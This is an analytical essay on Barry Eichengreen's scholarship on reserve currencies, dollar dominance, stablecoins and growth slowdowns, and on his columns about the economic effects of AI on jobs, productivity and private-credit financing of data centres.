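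Triffin never explained where his figures came from. Eichengreen and Flandreau (2009), in *The rise and fall of the dollar*, replaced them with data from central bank archives covering about 80 per cent of the world's foreign exchange reserves. They found that the dollar first overtook sterling in the mid-1920s and widened its lead later in the decade. Sterling regained the lead after the United States devalued in 1933. For much of the interwar period, the two currencies had roughly equal shares. Sterling was clearly ahead before 1914, but even then it was not the only reserve currency. An earlier scholar estimated that its share fell from 64 per cent in 1899 to 48 per cent in 1913, while the French franc's rose from 15 to 31 per cent, largely because of Russian balances in Paris.

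Evidence from private finance supports the same conclusion. In *The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England* (2010), Flandreau and Eichengreen dated the shift to the dollar in trade credit to the First World War and the years just after it. They attributed the shift partly to the Federal Reserve, which made the new dollar trade bills easier to trade by buying and selling them. In the market for international bonds, Eichengreen, Livia Chitu and Arnaud Mehl found that the dollar had overtaken sterling by 1929, helped mainly by the development of American financial markets. The three brought this research together in *How Global Currencies Work* (2018).

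These findings seriously challenge the claim that a currency's lead lasts for generations and, once lost, never returns. They offer weaker support for the idea that several reserve currencies can coexist comfortably. The shared system of the 1920s lasted only a few years, and central banks abandoned both sterling and the dollar for gold in the early 1930s. The dollar has dominated since 1945.

In 2011 Eichengreen expected the euro and China's renminbi to become the dollar's main rivals. He now says that the euro has gained "zero ground" since 2001 and that the renminbi's progress has stalled. Much of the dollar's lost share of central bank reserves has gone to smaller currencies such as the Australian dollar and the Norwegian krone. In Grand Continent's *Should we prepare for the end of the King Dollar?* (2026), he attributed this shift to digital trading, which has made small currencies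 much cheaper to buy and sell. The shift fits his broader argument against network effects.

### *Money Beyond Borders*

Eichengreen's latest book, *Money Beyond Borders* (2026), follows the cross-border use of money from the first coins, in the seventh century BCE, to cryptocurrency. According to Caleb Zakarin in *Money Beyond Borders with Barry Eichengreen*, the book argues that the factors that spread a currency abroad eventually lead people to abandon it, and that the dollar is on the downward side of this cycle. Interviews with Eichengreen suggest two ways a currency's spread can lead to its decline. Foreign demand for the currency can make the issuing country's exports too expensive, as in Florence and Amsterdam. The issuing country's power to impose sanctions also gives other governments a reason to hold something else.

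In his account, a leading currency needs an economy with strong trade and financial links to other countries, allied countries willing to hold it, and political institutions that stop the government from cheating its creditors. He stresses the institutions most, pointing out that every leading international currency has come from a democracy or republic with checks on the executive. He told Smick and Ullmann (2026), in *Eichengreen on Global Currencies*, that when he makes this point on visits to China, his audiences listen politely but do not respond.

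"Every" is too strong, because the book's own examples include the silver coins of the Spanish monarchy and the denarius, which kept circulating under the emperors after the Roman Republic ended. Silver coins had value as metal, so their users had less need to trust the issuer, and the rule may hold better for paper money and bonds. But that leaves only a few cases, mainly Dutch, British and American. All three countries were also rich trading powers with deep financial markets, so it is hard to tell how much the checks on government contributed on their own.

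Eichengreen considers American politics a bigger threat to the dollar than the American economy. He points to growing public debt, doubts about the independence of the Federal Reserve and the rule of law, and allies' loss of trust. When Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, the dollar fell, although it usually rises in a crisis. It rose by about 2 per cent in the first weeks of the Iran war in 2026, which Eichengreen thought a small gain for so large a shock. He does not expect a new president in 2029 to undo the damage, because foreigners have now seen how weak American institutions can be.

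### Stablecoins

Stablecoins are digital tokens that private companies promise to redeem at a fixed value, nearly always one dollar. The companies back that promise with assets such as US Treasury bills. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, lets the government license stablecoin issuers, and supporters hope it will increase demand for dollars and government debt. Eichengreen accepts that this would be convenient for the US government, but he attributes the law to lobbying by crypto companies and sees no coherent dollar strategy in it.

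He also doubts that stablecoins will work well as money. A dollar in one bank is worth the same as a dollar in another, but nobody knows whether Amazon would accept a coin issued by Walmart. If many holders wanted their money back at once, issuers would have to sell Treasury bills, perhaps faster than dealers could buy them. So far, he says, people use stablecoins mainly to buy and sell other crypto assets, send money home and make illicit payments.

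Eichengreen expects the shared digital ledger underlying these coins to last. He would rather see it used for ordinary bank deposits in digital form and for digital currencies issued by central banks, as the European Central Bank and the People's Bank of China are planning. Banks are already supervised, and a central bank's own money provides final settlement. He told Katsomitros that the United States is "betting on the wrong horse" by backing private coins instead. Much will depend on the details of the regulations, which had not been written when he gave his interview to Grand Continent in February 2026.

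### Leaving the dollar with nowhere to go

The lack of a good alternative has protected the dollar for decades, as it protected sterling in the 1930s, when the United States had three banking crises. In 2026, Eichengreen worries that people may abandon the dollar anyway. The euro area has no common treasury, and only three of its governments have top ratings from every agency. Their bonds total about €3 trillion, against $30–40 trillion of US Treasuries. The renminbi is issued by a state whose leaders can change the rules overnight. If confidence in the dollar broke, banks and firms could lack enough widely accepted money to pay for trade and refinance their loans, as in the early 1930s. "I'm not predicting, but I am worrying," he told Smick and Ullmann.

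Much would depend on the Federal Reserve's swap lines, through which it lends dollars to foreign central banks in exchange for their currencies, so that they can rescue local banks that have dollar debts. Eichengreen fears that a future White House might press the Fed to reserve these lines for friendly governments. He advises Europe to arrange other sources of dollars, but doubts that Asian central banks would share theirs in an emergency. In 1932–33, he recalled, the Chicago Federal Reserve Bank would not send its spare gold to New York because it thought it might need the gold itself. The example lends some support to Schwartz, since it is hard to count on rival governments to cooperate if two branches of one central bank would not.

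There is little sign so far of a flight from the dollar. It made up 56.70 per cent of the world's foreign exchange reserves in the second quarter of 2026, down from 57.18 per cent in the first, according to the IMF figures in EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). Central Banking's *Dollar’s share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) attributed the fall to a rise in euro holdings. The figures leave out gold, which many central banks have been buying. They also leave out dollars held by state banks and public pension funds, which is why Brad Setser and Alex Etra argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that changes of half a point hardly matter. Japan's public pension fund alone has foreign assets of $986 billion, almost as much as the government's reserves.

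In a review of *Money Beyond Borders* for the IMF's magazine, F&D (2026), the Oxford economic historian Catherine Schenk wrote that Eichengreen was too quick to dismiss alternatives to the dollar. She argued that political upheaval since he finished the book had made them more likely, especially if the European Union drew closer together, relations between the United States and China worsened, or someone produced a workable stablecoin that was not tied only to the dollar. Eichengreen has come slightly closer to her view on the euro, and says that European leaders now have a reason to act. But he thinks that creating enough safe euro bonds will probably require a change to the EU's treaties, and that a loss of confidence in the dollar could come much sooner than that.

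## From economic growth to automation and AI

Besides money and crises, Eichengreen has studied why economies grow fast for a time and then slow down. In *The European Economy since 1945* (2007), he traced western Europe's rapid postwar growth to institutions it had inherited. A description of the book from Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences lists trade unions built on solidarity, cohesive employers' associations and governments intent on growth. Unions limited their wage demands, and firms invested the profits in methods that American companies had already tried.

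Economists call growth extensive when output rises mainly through more investment in known technology. Intensive growth depends on innovation and may need quite different institutions. According to *Historia economica da Europa desde 1945, por Barry Eichengreen* (2007), a review of his book, Eichengreen thought Soviet institutions were not bad at extensive growth but awful at intensive growth. Western Europe had a milder version of the problem. In *Enriched by united progress*, Dixon reported Eichengreen's view that the information technology of the 1990s favoured the American model of low taxes and deregulation.

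### When growth slows

With the economists Donghyun Park and Kwanho Shin, Eichengreen then looked for the point at which fast growth ends. They counted an economy as fast-growing if its output per person had grown by at least 3.5 per cent a year over seven years, and as slowing down if that rate then fell by at least two percentage points (Eichengreen 2011). In *When Fast-Growing Economies Slow Down* (2012), they found that slowdowns typically came when income per person reached about $17,000 in 2005 prices, a level they expected China to reach by 2015 or soon after. Countries that kept their currencies undervalued were more likely to slow down. But their *Growth Slowdowns Redux* (2013) found slowdowns at widely differing incomes, so $17,000 is not a fixed threshold.

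Eichengreen, Park and Shin also studied total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. If a country's labour and capital both grow by 2 per cent and its output grows by 3 per cent, total factor productivity has grown by about 1 per cent. Economists often use it to measure technical progress, although it also reflects changes in management and errors in the data. Their paper *The Global Productivity Slump* reported that it grew by 1 per cent a year worldwide in 1996–2006 and by half that in 2007–12. By 2014 its growth had hovered around zero for three years.

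Eichengreen joined the debate on secular stagnation, the idea that rich economies can get stuck with too little investment, slow growth and low interest rates. In a 2015 paper he compared four explanations and thought history best supported one of them, the falling price of investment goods. When computers and machines get cheaper, firms can borrow less to buy the equipment they need.

*The Populist Temptation* (2018) is about the people who lose from economic change. Eichengreen followed populist revolts from the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, to Brexit and the election of Donald Trump. According to a *Foreign Affairs* review quoted in The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2018), he argued that populism thrives when insecurity exposes a conflict between the interests of the people and those of the elites. He thought governments could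 head it off with social insurance, as Bismarck's Germany did, and wrote that such programmes "indicated that the political class was listening" (quoted in LSE's *The Populist Temptation*).

In *The Populist Temptation*, Eichengreen considered modern remedies that included a universal income and taxes on robots, according to Yee (2018). Yee thought the book had too little on the psychology and ideology that draw people to populists. In his review, *The Historical Perspective on the Trump Puzzle*, the economist Konstantin Sonin called for a model that could distinguish a destructive populist wave from a political system's constructive adjustment to new circumstances. The book lacks such a model, so it is better at explaining past revolts than at predicting new ones.

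Only the order of publication links this research to Eichengreen's columns on AI. The final version of *The Global Productivity Slump* appeared in the autumn of 2017. The first of his columns on automation discussed here followed in December, and his book on populism came out in 2018. In the columns he uses productivity statistics, the steam engine and the 2008 crisis to think about AI, but he does not explain why he took up the subject.

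The three columns below discuss AI in terms of jobs, incomes and finance. They don't cover the danger that people could lose control of AI systems, the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, or the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. These omissions don't show what Eichengreen thinks about those questions.

### "Two Myths About Automation"

In *Two Myths About Automation*, a Project Syndicate column of December 2017, Eichengreen disputed the belief that technology was destroying jobs faster and faster. The research firm Forrester had forecast that automation would eliminate 9 per cent of American jobs in 2018. He replied that total factor productivity had stagnated since 2005 in the United States and other rich countries, which is hard to reconcile with machines rapidly taking over people's work.

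He added that the mix of occupations had been changing more slowly since the 1980s. The measure he cited, from the economist Timothy Taylor, adds the jobs gained in growing occupations to the jobs lost in shrinking ones. Both statistics were good evidence against the claim that an acceleration had already begun, but much weaker evidence about what AI would do later. Figures for a whole economy can also hide upheaval in a few occupations.

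Eichengreen also argued that AI "transformed" professional jobs without threatening them. He granted that machines could already help to read x-rays and could search for legal precedents more efficiently than junior lawyers. But a divorce lawyer still has to judge whether a particular client should negotiate or go to court. Nurses' aides would keep using what they know about patients' moods, even alongside robots that lift patients, give physical therapy and eventually offer comfort.

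This distinction depends on an assumption about demand. Suppose legal research takes up 40 per cent of the hours of a firm's 100 junior lawyers, and AI takes over all of it. Sixty lawyers can now do the remaining work, and the firm will need all 100 only if demand for that work grows by two-thirds. Otherwise 40 people could lose their jobs even though the job of a junior lawyer still exists.

His remedy was training. German workers sit on company boards and can insist that companies keep investing in their skills, while unions and employers' associations run training schemes to federal standards. The United States has little of this, so he proposed tax credits for firms that pay for their employees' lifelong learning, instead of a tax break on capital spending. The German arrangements closely resemble those he thought had helped Europe catch up but were less suited to innovation. Both views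 could be right, since teaching people to use a technology is different from inventing it.

Nine years later, the productivity figures still show no clear acceleration due to AI. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI had so far had little effect on American productivity. They thought the recent pickup probably reflected causes that predate generative AI, which produces text, images and code. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) cited official figures showing that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder, rose by only 0.2 per cent over the year. The two figures cover different periods, so they are only roughly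 comparable.

Other economists read the data differently. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated in Feng Difan's *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (2026), for the Chinese outlet Yicai, that output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since late 2019. He thought AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD calculated that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, and that total factor productivity was falling in 2026. Output per hour can rise without technical progress when workers get more equipment, and American firms have been buying a lot of it.

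The technology has advanced rapidly. Carollo and colleagues note that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks and that AI tools already appear to speed up research. They expect large and lasting effects on productivity, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Eichengreen's statistics from 2017 therefore don't rule out a later acceleration in productivity growth.

The evidence on jobs is also mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The lack of widespread displacement supports Eichengreen, but the gap for young workers points to a weakness in his argument, because he based his reassurance on knowledge that people acquire on the job, which beginners do not have yet. A tax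 credit for training employees would not help people whom firms never hire.

AI may not be the only cause of that gap, and Carollo and colleagues call its effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed so far. Mihov gives an example that fits Eichengreen's view well. AI can now interpret x-rays and other scans, yet hospitals want more radiologists than before, because each can read many more images.

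### "Winners and Losers in the AI Arms Race"

In May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, Eichengreen predicted that generative AI would revolutionise the economy but declined to say when. He knew that a forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong, and he opened the article with a journalist's advice to give people a forecast or a date, but never both. The article, *Winners and Losers in the AI Arms Race*, published by Project Syndicate and also by Diplomatic Courier, is mainly about which countries will gain.

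The United States had a head start, thanks to its venture capital and the close ties between its companies and universities. Eichengreen thought people could exaggerate this advantage. Britain commercialised the steam engine and became the first industrial country. Its lead lasted for decades, but by the late nineteenth century the United States had overtaken it in income per person. Netscape was early to the market for web browsers and lost its lead to Microsoft. These cases show that a pioneer can fall behind, but not how often this happens.

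Eichengreen wrote that China spent nearly as much as the United States on research and development, and that its leaders could raise that spending without resistance from a legislature. Privacy concerns would not hold China back either. In Europe, strict rules might slow the technology down, but they could also help developers build on one another's work. He cited the mobile phone, which spread faster in Europe than in the United States partly because European countries had agreed on a common standard.

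Eichengreen thought poorer countries were most at risk, because their main advantage is cheap labour. Robots could close off the usual route to growth through factory exports, and chatbots and coding tools could close off growth through service industries in India and the Philippines. He also saw possible benefits, and mentioned a company that uses satellite images and machine learning to advise small farmers in Kenya. AI could also assess borrowers where there are no bank branches and tutor children where teachers are scarce.

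It is too early to say who has won. According to Carollo and colleagues, open models, many of them Chinese, are improving quickly, but fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who use AI were using open models in March 2026. That figure is little evidence about the rest of the world.

Eichengreen ended the column by saying there was "no reason" why AI should not create more winners than losers, as earlier technologies had. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

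1. Technological change has always created both winners and losers.
2. Earlier technologies created more winners than losers.
3. AI is like those technologies in the ways that decided who won and who lost.
4. AI should therefore create more winners than losers.

His own example casts doubt on the second premise. He wrote that British factory goods ruined handicraft industries in China and India, where income per person stagnated and even fell. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that those two countries had more than half of the world's people in 1820. In the middle of the nineteenth century, there might well have been more losers than winners, although some people may have gained even where average income fell, and British factories were not the only cause of the decline. The premise looks much safer over two centuries, since industrial technology eventually raised incomes almost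 everywhere, though too late to help Indian weavers in 1830.

The third premise has some support. Economists regard AI, like steam, as a general-purpose technology. Carollo and colleagues define this as one that spreads widely, prompts further inventions and keeps improving, and they think AI appears to meet all three conditions. This definition explains why such a technology raises productivity, but not who benefits. In *The Populist Temptation*, Eichengreen gave social insurance much of the credit for protecting the losers, and governments had to choose to provide it. The conclusion would be stronger if it depended on governments making that choice.

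In its summary of the column, Project Syndicate promises "widely shared net benefits", which goes further than Eichengreen did. Winners can outnumber losers without a net benefit. If 60 people gain $100 each and 40 lose $200 each, the group loses $2,000 overall.

### "After the AI Bubble Bursts"

In Eichengreen's view, the scale of AI companies' data-centre construction was helping to push up American interest rates by October 2026. In 2015, by contrast, he had tried to explain why investment was weak. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, that the construction will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is 3.63 per cent of American GDP a year, a larger share than the railway boom took.

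Eichengreen (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Bursts*, asked what would happen if income from AI disappointed investors. Income could fall short if AI raised productivity less than its promoters say, or if customers ran small models on their own machines. Share prices would then fall sharply, but he did not think this alone would cause a financial crisis, because he saw little evidence that banks and insurers held many AI shares. Shareholders who lose money mostly have to spend less, but a lender that has borrowed still owes its creditors when its loans go bad, so the losses can spread.

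Data centres cost more than their sponsors can pay out of spare cash, so much of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans negotiated privately by investment funds that are not banks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund lends $900 million to a data-centre developer. It raises half of this from pension funds and insurance companies and borrows the other half from a bank, with the loan as collateral. The fund can also sell the loan to a separate company, a special purpose vehicle, which pays for it by issuing bonds. This is securitisation. The bonds come in tranches, and the holders of the safest tranche get their money first. If few tenants turn up and the developer repays only $720 million, the losses fall like this:

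| Illustrative figures, in $ millions | Put in | Gets back |
|---|---|---|
| **If the fund keeps the loan** | | |
| Bank | 450 | 450 |
| Pension funds and insurers | 450 | 270 |
| **If the fund securitises the loan** | | |
| Safest tranche | 600 | 600 |
| Middle ("mezzanine") tranche | 200 | 120 |
| Riskiest tranche | 100 | 0 |

A loss of 20 per cent on the loan costs the pension funds and insurers 40 per cent of their money, because the bank has first claim. The bank loses nothing until losses exceed half of the loan. Eichengreen is concerned about securitisation because funds sell the mezzanine tranche to other asset managers, and the public knows too little about how risky it is or who holds it. The secrecy reminded him of the 2007–08 crisis, which he wrote about in *Hall of Mirrors*.

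He also worried about insurance. Private credit firms have been buying insurance companies and can fill the insurers' portfolios with their own loans. If the loans failed, the parent firm might be able to rescue its insurer. Otherwise state guarantee funds would have to step in, but healthy insurers finance those funds and might all be in trouble at once. The last resort would be a federal bailout, like that of the insurer AIG in 2008.

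Meta's Hyperion data centre is an example of such hidden borrowing. According to Xu Chao's *The Biggest Investment Wave in History*, in Wallstreetcn, a vehicle that Meta set up with the private credit firm Blue Owl borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion. The debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet because Meta has only a minority stake in the vehicle. Meta rents the site on successive four-year leases and must pay compensation if it leaves and the site has lost value. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the debt in such structures at about $1.4 trillion and thinks banks hold roughly half. This supports Eichengreen's suspicion that banks are more exposed than they look. But Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to speak of a risk to the whole financial system, and he too wants better disclosure.

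Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, argues against expecting a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. Before that crisis, firms holding risky mortgage assets had borrowed 30 to 40 times their own capital or more, much of it overnight, against securities that nearly everyone thought safe. The companies that make many of today's private credit loans have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of their own capital and do not depend on overnight loans. Lenders also know they are taking a risk. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, issued bonds at 9.6 per cent that now yield about 15 per cent. Furman still expects any serious trouble to start in finance. The five biggest AI spenders used about half of their operating cash flow for investment in 2024 and 95 per cent over the latest four quarters.

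Furman's figures make a 2008-style collapse look less likely than Eichengreen's comparison suggests. But they do not show who holds the mezzanine bonds, and the projects can borrow very heavily even if their lenders borrow little. At Hyperion, debt finances 90 per cent of the assets. Wary lenders can also cause failures, because a company that would have survived refinancing at 9.6 per cent may fail if it has to pay 15 per cent.

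AI shares fell sharply that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Three weeks later Furman still thought the risk of a financial crisis was relatively low, which fits Eichengreen's view that a fall in share prices need not cause one. Furman's assessment does not test Eichengreen's claim about debt, which depends on whether data centres earn enough to repay their loans.

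Blakeley (2026), in *The AI boom is running out of credit*, reported that yields on the highest-rated data-centre bonds had risen from below 5 per cent at the start of the year to nearly 7 per cent in November. Investors were asking for more compensation, but higher yields don't mean that borrowers have defaulted. The real test will come if many data centres are half-empty when their owners have to refinance.
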